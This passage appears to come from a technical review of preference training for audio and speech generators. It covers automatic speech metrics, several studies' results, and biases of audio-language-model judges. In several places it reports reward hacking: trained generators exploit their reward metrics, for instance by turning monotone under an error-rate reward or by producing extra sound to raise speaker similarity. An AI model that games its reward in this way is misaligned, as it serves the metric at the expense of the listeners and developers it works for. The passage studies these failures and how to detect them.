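In the Resonate table, each reward does best on its own kind of score. Li and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, for the final "yes" scores to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but this model belongs to the same family as the judge used in training and may make the same mistakes. TangoFlux has a similar problem because it used one version of CLAP to choose its training pairs and a closely related version to test the result.

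A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose CLAP scores and listeners' opinions both follow a bell curve, with correlation $\rho$. Picking the best of five clips by CLAP score raises that score by 1.16 standard deviations on average, whatever the value of $\rho$, but raises listeners' opinion by only $1.16\rho$. With Takano and colleagues' figure of 0.28, that is about a third of a standard deviation.

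This weakens one of TangoFlux's main claims, that its pairs are better than earlier preference data. After one round of training, the CLAP score was 0.453 with CRPO pairs, 0.448 with Audio-Alpaca and 0.437 with BATON's human labels, but a test based on CLAP favours pairs that CLAP chose. The KL divergence, which doesn't depend on CLAP, was only slightly better, at 1.18 against 1.20 for both alternatives. TangoFlux also used only automatic scores to compare fresh pairs with old ones, and CLAP with the language model as a reward.

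Listeners compared the finished TangoFlux with three other generators on 50 new captions. Its average rank was 1.1 for fit to the caption and 1.7 for sound quality, ahead of Tango 2 at 1.9 and 2.4. But the test did not include the version of TangoFlux from before CRPO, so differences in architecture and training data could explain some or all of its lead.

Resonate reports a proper but small before-and-after test. Ten audio experts rated ten clips, and the average rose from 3.37 to 3.83 for fit and from 3.44 to 3.86 for quality. If ratings of the same clip have a correlation of 0.1, the hundred ratings are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the gains are still about two and a half times their standard error. However, ten clips cover only a narrow range of what a sound-effect generator has to do.

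A modest number of human ratings can make the score more reliable. Takano and colleagues trained CLAP further on 1,925 clips with about four ratings each. Its rank correlation with listeners rose from 0.28 to 0.46 overall, and from 0.14 to 0.31 on Tango 2's clips. At 10 cents per rating, those labels would cost about $770. Lin and colleagues trained an audio language model on human ratings and reached a correlation of 0.59 on RELATE, versus 0.44 for CLAP and 0.47 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without such training. They still recommend regular listening tests, because a generator can learn to exploit any automatic score.

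## Automatic speech metrics as rewards, and the prosody they miss

Speech is easier to score automatically than sound effects, because the developer knows which words a clip should contain and whose voice it should copy. Developers mostly use three measures to align TTS systems: error rates from a speech recogniser, speaker similarity and predicted MOS. Scoring another clip takes only computing time. But these measures capture little of the prosody, which is the pitch, stress, rhythm and pauses that make a sentence sound as if the speaker means it.

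### Which faults each measure detects

To calculate the word error rate (WER), a recogniser transcribes the clip and software compares the transcript with the intended text:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words, and $N$ the number of words in the text. If the text is "The train leaves at ten" and the transcript is "The train leaves leaves at", one word is extra and one is missing, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. The character error rate (CER) counts characters instead of words, which suits languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words.

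Error rates computed with a speech recogniser reveal skipped, repeated and garbled words. However, the recogniser makes its own mistakes, and it can use context to transcribe a badly pronounced word correctly. It also gives the same transcript for "I thought she knew" whichever word the speaker stresses.

To measure speaker similarity, a network trained to recognise people by their voices converts the generated clip and the voice sample into embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, as with CLAP. The score falls when the generator copies the wrong voice or drifts away from the right one. Because the network is trained to recognise the same person across different sentences and moods, training favours embeddings that change little with delivery.

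MOS predictors are trained on human ratings of audio clips. UTMOS was trained on ratings of synthetic speech, and DNSMOS on ratings of speech after noise removal. These predictors are useful for detecting noise, distortion and obviously robotic voices, but on the SpeechJudge benchmark, UTMOS was barely better than chance at predicting which of two clips listeners found more natural.

### Ranking ten clips at a time

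In 2024, Tian and colleagues tested all three measures on their TTS system from the first section, a model with 1.15 billion parameters trained on 55,000 hours of English speech. The model generated ten clips for each text and voice sample. The researchers ranked these by one measure, took preferred examples from the top fifth and rejected ones from the bottom fifth, and trained with DPO. In another version, they added up each clip's ranks on all three measures.

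| Measure used for ranking | WER | Speaker similarity | Predicted MOS (UTMOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.5% | 0.635 | 3.80 |
| WER | 3.6% | 0.653 | 3.95 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.5% | 0.668 | 3.95 |
| Predicted MOS | 3.3% | 0.649 | 4.25 |
| All three | 3.1% | 0.663 | 4.20 |
| Human recordings | 1.8% | 0.625 | 4.08 |

Every ranking improved all three scores, but ranking by WER reduced WER the least. Tian and colleagues suspect this is because recognition errors affect only part of a clip, while DPO changes the probability of the whole clip. Ties may also have contributed, since several of the ten clips often have no errors and WER can't rank those against each other.

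The trained model scored higher than real recordings on two metrics, which shows a limit of those metrics. For similarity to a sample of the speaker's voice, a real recording of the same person saying another sentence scored 0.625, while the model scored 0.663. People's voices vary from one sentence to the next, so a generator can score higher by varying less.

The best version, which also had ordinary training on the preferred clips before DPO, improved on measures that weren't used to choose its training data. WER from a different recogniser fell from 5.0% to 3.2%. DNSMOS rose by only 0.10, compared with 0.43 for UTMOS. One would expect this gap if part of the gain were specific to UTMOS, but it doesn't prove that the model exploited UTMOS, because the two predictors spread their scores differently.

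Training on preference pairs from one hour of speech, or 258 examples, worked nearly as well as training on pairs from the full 960-hour collection. A second round with newly generated clips raised WER from 3.1% to 5.1%, worse than before any preference training.

### Hard texts and a quarter of a million pairs

A good generator seldom misreads ordinary sentences, so these give few pairs with a clear difference in wording. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore made the texts harder in *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*. Their dataset, INTP, supplied the intelligibility labels that SpeechJudge used for comparison. It has 251,511 pairs, which would have cost about 179,000 dollars to label at SpeechJudge's price of 71 cents each.

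A language model, DeepSeek-V3, corrected real transcripts and then produced versions with repeated phrases or a mixture of English and Chinese. Some prompts also combined a text in one language with a voice sample in the other. Three TTS models with different designs then spoke the texts, and the researchers built pairs in three ways:

- **Within one model.** Each model spoke a text five times with different settings. The clips with the lowest and highest WER formed a pair if they differed by at least 6 percentage points.
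- **Between models.** The researchers compared clips from different models in the same way, which let each model learn from texts that another handled better.
- **With altered text.** DeepSeek-V3 changed the spelling so that a model would mispronounce the sentence, or a program changed the punctuation. "A panda eats shoots and leaves" became "A pan duh eights shots n leafs" in one version and "A panda eats, shoots, and leaves" in another. The resulting clip became the rejected example for the original sentence.

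The punctuation pairs are unusual because they train the model on phrasing without using a metric for it. The misplaced pauses make a clip worse even if a speech recogniser transcribes every word correctly. The researchers evaluated the separate effect of these pairs only with WER, speaker similarity and UTMOS, so the results don't show whether phrasing improved.

When people compared 1,000 pairs of clips of ordinary sentences, they found INTP's preferred clip more natural in 72% of pairs and less natural in 13%, with the rest ties. This is much better than WER's 57.9% on the SpeechJudge benchmark, which left out pairs with large differences in WER. INTP's labels were less reliable for CosyVoice 2, the strongest of four models in another check. Listeners marked 75% of its rejected clips as correctly read, so many of its supposed errors were probably mistakes by the recogniser.

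DPO on INTP improved all five models in the main test, including two that had produced none of INTP's clips. WER in this table is an average over ordinary, repetitive, mixed-language and cross-language cases. The last two columns show how listeners rated naturalness relative to the original model, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Model | WER | Clips read correctly | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 24.5% → 15.4% | 71% → 89% | 0.64 ± 0.12 |
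| F5-TTS | 17.8% → 9.6% | 69% → 85% | 0.44 ± 0.12 |
| MaskGCT | 14.0% → 9.7% | 87% → 94% | 0.32 ± 0.15 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 13.1% → 10.6% | 83% → 93% | 0.33 ± 0.12 |
| Ints | 12.0% → 8.0% | 89% → 94% | 0.17 ± 0.15 |

This is good evidence that cheap labels can make speech both more accurate and more natural. The gain in naturalness was smaller for models that already made fewer errors. On ordinary sentences, the gain was 0.24 ± 0.25 for CosyVoice 2 and 0.20 ± 0.36 for Ints, so listeners may have noticed no improvement.

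A second round with new clips from Ints reduced its average WER further, from 8.0% to 7.1%, though Zhang and colleagues found that this round helped much less than the first. Repeated rounds can therefore work, although they did not in the experiment by Tian and colleagues.

### Combining rewards in TTS-1

The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Inworld, describes a system that used the same kinds of measure as rewards for GRPO. Each measure first becomes a number between 0 and 1:

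$$R_{\text{WER}}=e^{-2.5\,\text{WER}},\qquad R_{\text{sim}}=\frac{\cos+1}{2},\qquad R_{\text{MOS}}=\frac{\text{DNSMOS}-1}{4}$$

Here $\cos$ is the speaker similarity. The developers took prompts from 1,000 hours of English speech and generated eight clips for each prompt. They trained three versions of the smaller model on one reward each, and each version improved on its own measure. A fourth version, trained on the sum of the three rewards, improved on all three measures.

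Equal weights don't give the measures equal influence. If the recogniser gets one word in ten wrong, the clip's reward falls by 0.22. Speaker similarity would have to drop by 0.44, or DNSMOS by 0.88, to lower the reward as much. Eight clips of one sentence in one voice will rarely differ by that much, so a single misrecognised word can outweigh everything else in the reward.

Reinforcement learning lowered WER from 7.9% to 6.3% in the smaller model and from 6.9% to 5.1% in the larger one. Listeners never compared the versions of each model from before and after this stage. About 20 people compared the finished models with three commercial systems, and the larger model won 59% to 61% of the votes against each. With only 28 to 46 votes per rival, those wins could be due to chance, and the test didn't measure what the rewards contributed.

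### Keeping only pairs on which the measures agree

Adding scores lets a large gain on one measure hide a loss on another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, which deals with models that repair noisy or damaged recordings. They preferred one clip over another only if it scored better on all four measures: NISQA, which predicts listening quality; DNSMOS; a comparison of content with the original; and speaker similarity. They collected about 80,000 pairs, of which 69,456 came from one model, AnyEnhance.

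If four measures each pick the better clip 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four pick the better clip in $0.6^4$, or 13.0%, of pairs and the worse one in $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs discards 84% of them, but the remaining labels are 84% correct. The developer can discard so many because the labels cost almost nothing. But agreement doesn't correct mistakes that the measures share. For example, if all four ignore intonation, they are no better than one at comparing clips that differ only in intonation.

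On one test collection, DPO raised AnyEnhance's NISQA score from 4.31 to 4.64 and its speaker similarity from 0.924 to 0.935. Its content score hardly changed, going from 0.829 to 0.834. On two other collections, speaker similarity fell slightly, from 0.955 to 0.954 and from 0.915 to 0.909. Requiring the preferred output in every training pair to score higher on every measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will improve on all of them.

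Two other restoration models also improved with only about 3,400 pairs each, so the method doesn't seem to need a very large dataset. The researchers report that listening tests confirmed the overall gains and that training on a single measure led to reward hacking. The models collapsed when the clean original was always the preferred example, much as recordings damaged the TTS models in the SpeechAlign section.

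### How a reward for correct words can flatten speech

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, describe what happened when they trained a Korean call-centre voice to make fewer errors. They started with Llasa-1B, a TTS language model, and trained it on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. Next they used GRPO with 1.6 million texts and this reward:

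$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}$$

$U_c$ falls from 1 towards 0 as CER rises. $U_\ell$ is higher when Whisper, the recogniser, finds the words more probable.

GRPO cut the character error rate from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the voice lost pitch range and became nearly monotone. Listeners liked it much less than the original.

The formula suggests a reason. Once every word is right, $U_c$ is 1 and can't improve, but $U_\ell$ can. Suppose two flawless clips differ only in delivery, and $U_\ell$ is 0.9 for a flat reading and 0.8 for a lively one. Their rewards are 0.96 and 0.91, and nothing in the reward favours lively delivery, so training favours the flat reading. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within the group, which turns even a tiny difference into a strong signal when the clips are otherwise equal.

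Shin and colleagues didn't test CER without the second term, so it isn't clear which part of the reward caused the damage. CER alone could have a similar effect if the recogniser makes more errors on words that the speaker rushes, whispers or draws out.

Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised the similarity score, but the model often kept producing sound after it had finished the text, and the character error rate (CER) reached 42.6%. Shin and colleagues describe this as partial reward hacking.

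### What 600 human pairs achieved

The researchers then tried human preferences. In each of three rounds, the current model generated new clips, people chose the clip they preferred in each of 200 pairs, and DPO trained the model on their choices. Each round used only its own pairs, with the previous round's model as the frozen copy. At the first section's price of 10 cents per judgement, all 600 labels would cost 60 dollars if one person judged each pair, but the paper doesn't say how many did.

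Twenty-seven people cast 596 votes on clips of 50 sentences from real calls. For each vote, they heard two clips without knowing which system had made them, then chose the one with more natural pitch and flow or declared a tie. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing.

| System | CER | Elo rating |
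|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.9% | 1150 |
| GRPO on CER and Whisper's probabilities | 2.2% | 754 |
| The same with speaker similarity | 42.6% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 (200 human pairs) | 5.8% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 (400 in total) | 3.6% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 (600 in total) | 3.3% | 1064 |
| Supertone, a commercial system | 3.0% | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs, a commercial system | 4.7% | 955 |
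| GPT-4o-mini-tts, a commercial system | 2.9% | 849 |

By the Elo formula, listeners would prefer the original model to the GRPO version 91% of the time, a difference unlikely to be chance. Even the version with a 42.6% error rate was rated higher than the accurate but monotone GRPO version, perhaps because listeners were asked about pitch and flow, not wording.

The evidence for the human labels is weaker. Only the second round's model beat the original, and its 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. By the formula in the section on listeners, confirming a lead that small would take about 600 votes between those two models alone. The study's 596 votes were spread over nine systems, or about 17 for each possible pairing. The first round's model was rated 53 points below the original, so the paper's statement that preference "rises" in that round is true only in comparison with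 the GRPO versions.

Shin and colleagues conclude that DPO "restores" the variation that GRPO removed. However, model names such as "channel-base-dpo-v1" suggest that DPO started from the original model, "channel-base", and not from the GRPO version. If so, the experiment shows that a few hundred human preference pairs can train a model without removing variation, but not that they can restore variation already lost. To test that, the researchers would have to train the GRPO version on the same 200 pairs and ask listeners to compare it before and after.

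The third round also scored 126 points lower than the second. Shin and colleagues suggest that new pairs became less informative as the two clips grew more alike. That would explain why progress stopped, but not why the rating fell. With 200 labels a round, listeners' wrong choices may have contributed, and some of the fall may be noise in the votes.

### Why listeners liked one error-trained model and not another

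The INTP models also trained on error rates, yet listeners found them more natural, probably in part because they had more errors to fix. Their average WER before training was between 12% and 24%, and skipped or garbled words make speech sound unnatural. The Korean model already had a CER of 2.9%, so GRPO could remove only seven wrong characters per thousand, while the flat delivery affected every sentence.

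How the metric was used may matter just as much. INTP used WER to choose between two clips only when their scores differed by at least 6 percentage points. A small change in delivery would rarely cause a gap that large, so most of these pairs probably trained the models to avoid real reading errors. The GRPO reward compared all the clips in each group, however small the difference.

The two studies also differ in language, model and training method, so they don't separate these explanations. But their results are consistent with using error rates to remove mistakes that people can hear, and stopping once those are gone.

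### Finer rewards and rewards for delivery

Some newer methods try to show the generator where a mistake is, as FPO did with its marked segments. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (2025) uses a recogniser for this and criticises earlier work for scoring only whole utterances. The system in *Enhancing Stability and Fidelity for Zero-Shot TTS with a Multi-Level Evaluator* finds the start and end of each faulty segment. The generator can then replace only that segment or use the information for preference training.

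These methods should reduce unnecessary changes to words that were already right, but they don't indicate to the generator which of two correct readings has better intonation.

*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) uses separate rewards for pronunciation and speaking style. For the style reward, a frozen network from an existing TTS model, StyleTTS 2, reduces each clip to 128 numbers that describe its prosody. A small network uses these numbers to predict whether the clip resembles recordings by experts in speaking to older people, and is trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Expert demonstrations therefore replace listeners' labels. As with SpeechAlign, the reward could learn to detect recordings instead of good delivery, but limiting its input to prosody leaves fewer irrelevant differences it could rely on. It also favours the experts' style over other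 styles that listeners might like equally well.

*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the preferred clip in each pair was more expressive and better suited to the text.

A cheaper safeguard is to watch for flattened prosody during training. Software can compare the generator's pitch variation with that of real recordings, but a voice can pass this check with lively pitch in the wrong places. Short, regular listening tests would catch both problems. For a collapse as severe as the Korean model's, where listeners would choose the earlier version nine times out of ten, 20 or 30 votes on different sentences would usually be enough to detect it. At 10 cents per vote, that would cost 2 or 3 dollars. A milder decline would take more votes.

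## Audio language models as judges

An audio language model can judge qualities that speech recognisers and MOS predictors were not designed to measure. A developer gives it two clips, asks in plain words which one sounds more natural or more excited, and records the answer as a synthetic label. The developer can change the question in a minute, without any training data. But the model always gives an answer, so the developer must check whether it depends on the sound.

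### Setting up a judge

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the set-up affects accuracy. GPT-4o-Audio was given six tasks, each with about 200 pairs of clips. In three tasks, it judged whether a word was pronounced the same way in both clips, which clip had faster speech, or whether both clips had the same speaker. In the other three, it chose the better clip in English, Mandarin or Thai. Two people did the same tasks for comparison.

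| Set-up | Pronunciation | Speaking rate | Same speaker | English naturalness | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate clips | 46.0% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 70.5% | 60.2% |
| Separate clips, four worked examples | 46.5% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% |
| Both clips joined in one recording | 66.0% | 54.2% | 64.0% | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Clips joined, four examples also joined | 66.5% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 66.9% |
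| People | 69.5% | 77.8% | 83.0% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Joining the two clips raised average accuracy by five points. Adding four examples raised it another 1.5 points, which could be chance, but with eight examples it fell to 63.7%.

On English naturalness, the judge did as well as the human evaluators. However, the test used only pairs whose MOS differed by more than a point, and UTMOS got 77.5% of them right. For speaking rate, the correct answers came from a program that divided the number of speech sounds by the clip's length, so a developer has no reason to use a judge.

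Manakul and colleagues found that comparing clips was more reliable than scoring them individually, but this depends on the question asked. In Kuan and colleagues' sound-effects experiments, asking whether a single clip contained the right sounds worked better than asking which of two clips was better.

For spoken replies, Manakul and colleagues also tried using three separate prompts to judge the words, the delivery, and the clarity and naturalness, with the majority verdict deciding the winner. Separate prompts keep the judge from mixing up the criteria, but delivery gets only one vote in three, even when the user asked for a whisper.

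### Good rankings from unreliable labels

Using the three prompts, Gemini-2.5-Flash ranked 13 voice systems in nearly the same order as people had in 508 comparisons. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.85 for a single prompt. The benefit of separate prompts is uncertain because, with only 13 systems, the 95% interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.73 to 0.97. But GPT-4o-Audio also improved with separate prompts, from 0.73 to 0.80.

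A judge can rank systems this well and still mislabel many pairs. Suppose listeners would prefer system A's clip to system B's in 65% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 70% of pairs, whichever system made the better clip. The judge then picks A in

$$0.65\times0.7+0.35\times0.3=56\%$$

of pairs. Over 500 pairs, it will almost certainly put A first, although about 150 of its 500 labels are wrong.

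Preference training usually needs labels that compare two clips from the same generator, so a judge's good ranking of systems is little evidence that it labels these pairs accurately. Under the formula in the SpeechJudge section, a label that is right 70% of the time has a training value of 0.16, so many cheap labels can make up for random mistakes.

A judge's biases can do more harm in training than in evaluation. When people had rated two chatbot replies equally good, every judge that Manakul and colleagues tested chose the longer reply more often, despite instructions to ignore length. This bias had little effect on the system ranking because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and it didn't favour any particular system. A generator trained on these judgments would still learn to give longer replies.

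The order of the clips also affected the verdicts. GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders for 90% of the chatbot replies. But when asked which clip was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders for 49% of pairs.

### Synthetic labels in training

Align-SLM, the 2024 method for continuing spoken passages, used a text language model to judge transcripts instead of audio. A speech recogniser transcribed each continuation, the language model scored the transcripts, and the resulting preference pairs were used for DPO training. This suits a system whose main problem is incoherent content, but the labels contain no information about the voice.

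In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used text ratings to train an audio judge. They took chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and converted them to speech with seven TTS models. In each pair, they labelled the answer with the higher text rating as preferred. For delivery, they generated speech with the requested emotion, gender or cartoon voice and paired it with speech that had the wrong one, so they knew the right label in advance. This produced about 317,000 training examples on content and 4,270 on delivery.

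The resulting judge reached 82.79% agreement with human evaluators on content. This measure gives half credit for partial matches, such as a tie against a win, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. Exact matches averaged about 71%. GPT-4o reached 61% exact matches when judging Whisper's transcripts, which suggests that much of the task depends on the words.

SageLM's verdict on delivery was exactly right for 96% of pairs that differed in emotion. In a smaller version of the model, training on content alone lowered exact accuracy on delivery from 38% to 30%, and adding the 4,270 delivery examples raised it to 93%. The gain is large for such a small synthetic set, but the test pairs came from the same procedure, and telling a happy voice from a sad one is easier than choosing between two happy readings.

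Another weakness is that the content labels come from ratings of written answers, which may not match listeners' preferences, so the judge may reward replies that are tiring to hear. Ge and colleagues tested SageLM only as an evaluator and did not train a speech generator with it.

### A stronger teacher and a model that checks its work

*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* describes a generator trained on synthetic labels and then tested with listeners. The goal was for Qwen3-TTS to read an excited sentence excitedly even when the voice sample is flat. The researchers built pairs in four steps:

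1. A language model wrote texts that called for emotion, laughter and similar effects, or were hard to pronounce.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, the teacher, read each text once, and Qwen3-TTS read it ten times. The teacher's clip was the proposed winner.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the teacher's delivery really was more expressive and better suited to the text.
4. Voice-conversion software turned the winning clips into 500 other voices, and Qwen3-TTS produced new losing clips in those voices. Automatic measures and Gemini then filtered the pairs again.

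This left 20,000 pairs. The paper doesn't report how many candidates Gemini rejected or include a version trained without Gemini's check, so the value of the check is unknown.

The researchers first trained the model with DPO on these pairs. They then used GSPO, a method related to GRPO, with rewards for prosody as scored by Gemini, predicted MOS, word accuracy and speaker similarity. Finally, they trained the model to make the same predictions from a flat voice sample as it made from an expressive one. In the results below, the first column comes from a benchmark judged by a model, and the other columns are listeners' ratings from 1 to 5.

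| Version | Emotion benchmark | Prosody | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5 | 3.45 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| After DPO | 66.8 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| After GSPO | 69.6 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 4.15 | 3.95 |
| Final | 81.2 | 3.95 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.80 |

Listeners confirmed the improvement in delivery, but it was much smaller than the benchmark suggests. They also found the final model's voices slightly less similar to the samples. In a separate test with flat voice samples, 20 listeners preferred the final model 67% of the time and the baseline 26%.

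In the ablations, using 500 voices gave a benchmark score of 89.8 on one speaker, compared with 86.9 for 100 voices and the same number of pairs. Removing Gemini's prosody reward from GSPO had a much larger effect, lowering the emotion score from 92.3 to 62.9. If both ablations used the same speaker, GSPO without that reward undid all of DPO's gain, since the original model scored 65.2. Similarly, the Korean call-centre voice became monotone when its reward covered only the words. An imperfect judge of delivery can therefore still be useful as a counterweight to the other metrics.

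Gemini's preference labels matched people's on 80.1% of pairs. The paper doesn't report how similar the paired clips were, so the figure may not hold for pairs of readings from the same generator.

### What listeners and judges chose

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* tested whether judges respond to features that have little to do with quality. It covered SpeechJudge's two reward models, UniSRM, another trained judge called SQ-LLM, and two versions of Gemini. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

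- **Loudness.** They made 80 synthetic clips 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter.
- **Silence.** They added half a second or a second of silence to both ends of the same clips.
- **Content.** They compared 149 concise sentences with fuller sentences that had the same meaning.
- **Emotion.** They used recordings of ten people reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices.

Fifteen listeners compared the clips in a sample of 60 pairs, choosing the one with better naturalness and speech quality. The table shows the share of times the altered clip was chosen, with ties counted as half. The judges' figures cover the full sets, and the ranges show results across the five judges that can compare two clips.

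| Comparison | Listeners | Judges, average | Judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder or unchanged | 61% | 58% | 54–62% |
| Fuller or concise sentence | 55% | 71% | 57–85% |
| Sad or neutral voice | 22% | 40% | 33–56% |
| Happy or neutral voice | 41% | 53% | 47–60% |

People share the judges' bias toward louder speech, so paying listeners would not remove it. The judges differed from listeners most clearly in how often they preferred fuller sentences to concise ones. Lengthening the concise clips with silence or repetition did not make the judges prefer them, which suggests that the judges favoured the extra words rather than the longer duration. SpeechJudge's model, however, chose the fuller sentence only 57% of the time, well within the margin of error of the listeners' figure.

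Listeners and the judges both tended to disfavour sad voices, but listeners did so more strongly. Listeners leaned towards neutral over happy voices, while the judges slightly preferred happy ones. This second difference is less certain because the listeners' result came from 15 pairs and was not statistically significant.

Silence mainly affected one judge, UniSRM, which chose the clip with a second of silence at each end only 7% of the time. The other judges that compared such pairs chose it between 42% and 51% of the time. Listeners didn't judge these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have disliked the silence.

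Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely reduced its preference for fuller sentences, from 70.1% to 69.5%. UniSRM's explanations of its verdicts on the loudness pairs never used words such as "loud" or "volume", so a developer reading them would not discover the loudness bias.

### Choosing a position instead of a clip

In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured how often six judges chose the same position, first or second, even after the clips were swapped. They presented 60 pairs of clips in both orders and asked which clip sounded more natural. The pairs should have been easy to judge, because the two clips' mean opinion scores (MOS) differed by 1.7 points on average.

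Gemini-3-Flash did best, but for 42% of pairs it chose the same position in both orders, and so picked a different clip each time. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking did this for every pair. A judge that always does this is right exactly half the time, because the better clip is in the chosen position in one of the two orders.

These figures also show what a developer gains by keeping only consistent verdicts. If a judge sticks to a position on a fraction $\ell$ of pairs and is right on a fraction $a$ of the rest, its overall accuracy is

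$$g=\frac{\ell}{2}+(1-\ell)\,a$$

Gemini's overall accuracy was 69%, so $a$ is about 83%. Asking twice and discarding the pairs with contradictory answers would keep 58% of the pairs, and their labels would be much more accurate.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, however. In another test, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct compared clean recordings with very noisy ones and was right 26% of the time overall. On 38% of pairs, it chose the same position after the clips were swapped. By the same formula, it chose the noisy clip in about 89% of its consistent verdicts, so discarding the contradictory ones would have lowered the labels' accuracy from 26% to about 11%.

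Joining the clips into one recording helped in AudioJudge, but it isn't always best. On naturalness, GPT-Audio stuck to a position for 76% of pairs with joined clips and 42% with separate ones, though it was right only about half the time either way. Gemini showed the reverse effect when it had to match a speaker's voice, sticking to a position in 17% of cases with joined clips and in all cases with separate ones.

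### Faults that judges miss

An audio language model may miss important faults in speech even if clip order and loudness don't affect its judgments. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested four audio language models and four MOS predictors on synthetic speech, some of it with deliberately added faults such as wrong sounds, misplaced stress, distorted intonation and emotions that didn't fit the text. After three linguists checked the speech, the test set contained 860 labelled clips covering ten kinds of fault. Half of the clips were faulty.

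The audio models were best at detecting wrong sounds. When Gemini 3.5 Flash had the transcript and a description of all ten kinds of fault, its single overall verdict correlated at 0.49 with the linguists' labels for wrong sounds. With equal numbers of good and faulty clips, that correlation corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 74%. Asking about naturalness without the transcript or the descriptions gave a correlation close to zero.

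No audio model reliably detected faulty intonation with any prompt. The linguists agreed less about intonation than about most other faults, which makes this result less certain. Some MOS predictors responded to faulty intonation, perhaps because the pitch-editing software left audible traces. Those predictors missed wrong sounds and wrong word stress entirely.

Asking for ten separate scores in one prompt often made the results worse. Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-2-Mini gave almost every clip full marks. Asking about one fault at a time worked in only a few cases, and with so many combinations of model, prompt and fault, a few successes would appear by chance. The faults were also artificial, and Bamgbose and colleagues expect subtler natural ones to be harder to detect.

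### Errors that cancel and errors that a generator learns

We can separate these errors with a simple model of a judge that extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first clip wins})}{P(\text{second clip wins})}=(q_1-q_2)+\gamma\,(f_1-f_2)+\delta$$

Here $q$ is the quality the judge can detect, $f$ is an irrelevant feature such as loudness, $\gamma$ is the judge's bias towards that feature, and $\delta$ is its bias towards the first position. Swapping the clips applies $\delta$ to the other clip, so averaging the results from the two orders cancels it. The $\gamma$ term remains because swapping does not change which clip is louder.

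A generator trained on these labels therefore learns the reward $q+\gamma f$. The judges' 58% preference for a clip that is 6 decibels louder corresponds to a $\gamma f$ of about 0.31. In the first section's formula for the best generator, with $\beta=0.1$, this bias multiplies the louder clip's probability relative to the quieter clip's by $e^{3.1}$, or about 23. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows how it can amplify a slight bias.

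Software can easily remove some biases before the judge compares the clips, by setting both to the same loudness and trimming the silence at their ends. The preference for fuller sentences doesn't matter when two TTS clips read the same text, but it would affect comparisons of spoken chatbot replies, which can differ in wording. A bias towards cheerful voices is harder to remove, because changing the emotion changes the speech itself.

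Averaging also can't recover a part of $q$ that the judge's labels don't reflect. If a judge doesn't detect intonation, collecting more of its labels won't help the generator learn which word to stress.

### When a machine label can stand in for a listener

The judge must first detect the relevant quality from the sound alone. Park and colleagues showed why by giving judges a recording along with a written description that contained a deliberately wrong label. Four of the six judges could identify the language almost perfectly from the sound, and they ignored wrong labels for it. None identified emotions correctly more than 68% of the time, and when the emotion label was wrong, five of the six were right at most 10% of the time.

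The same weakness could affect pipelines in which a model checks a proposed winner, as Gemini did for the expressive TTS pairs. Asking the model to choose the winner without showing it the proposed label would avoid this risk.

The clips also have to differ enough for the model to judge them reliably. Manakul and colleagues found that position bias grew as the gap in MOS narrowed. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with listeners less often on SpeechJudge's training pairs than on its pairs with unanimous listener votes. Machine labels are therefore better for telling a flat reading from an expressive one than for choosing between two good readings.

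Because accuracy varied so much between tasks and formats, developers still need to compare the judge with listeners on clips from the generator they plan to train. If the judge agrees with people about 70% of the time, about 320 comparisons measure that rate with a margin of error of five percentage points, and they cost $32 at 10 cents each. A few hundred comparisons can also help correct the judge, as in SpeechCritic, which the next section covers.

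## Stretching a few hundred human comparisons: SpeechCritic

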